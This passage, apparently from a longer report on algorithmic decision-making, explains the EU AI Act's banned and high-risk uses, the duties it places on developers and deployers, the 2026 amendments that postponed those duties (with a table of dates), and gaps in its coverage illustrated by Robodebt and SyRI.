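The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some and setting enforceable norms for others. For example, it bans using AI to predict, from a profile or personality traits alone, that a person will commit a crime. It also bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer cannot make a banned use legal by showing that the software is accurate or treats groups equally.

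The Act allows other uses that it considers high-risk, including many systems for hiring, credit, education and public benefits, but attaches duties to them. Developers have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers have to assign competent people to that oversight. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it, much like the pause in the welfare example, and inform the developer and the authorities. National authorities can also order a system off the market.

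In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives July 27 as the day the amendments took effect, and Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies, lists the new dates for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **August 1, 2024** | The Act enters into force. |
| **February 2, 2025** | The first bans apply. |
| **July 27, 2026** | The amendments enter into force. |
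| **December 2, 2027** | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The original date was August 2, 2026. |
| **August 2, 2028** | Duties apply to high-risk AI built into products. |

The EU wanted technical standards and guidance to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Companies can hardly comply with a rule if nobody has explained how. But the delay also lets hiring systems run for another 16 months without these duties. The EU could have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready. That would have protected applicants from bad systems but also denied them the benefits of good ones. Instead, the EU let deployment continue under existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

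Although the amendments weakened some rules, they also banned certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports. They also gave organisations more scope to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help fill gaps like the missing data on some applicants' race that spoiled many of New York's audits.

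The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which would exclude some of the worst public systems. It would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. It is unclear whether the Act would have covered SyRI, because the government described the software as a simple decision tree but would not let anyone verify this. The court in The Hague could rule against SyRI without knowing what kind of software it was, because the right to a private life does not depend on the technology a government uses.
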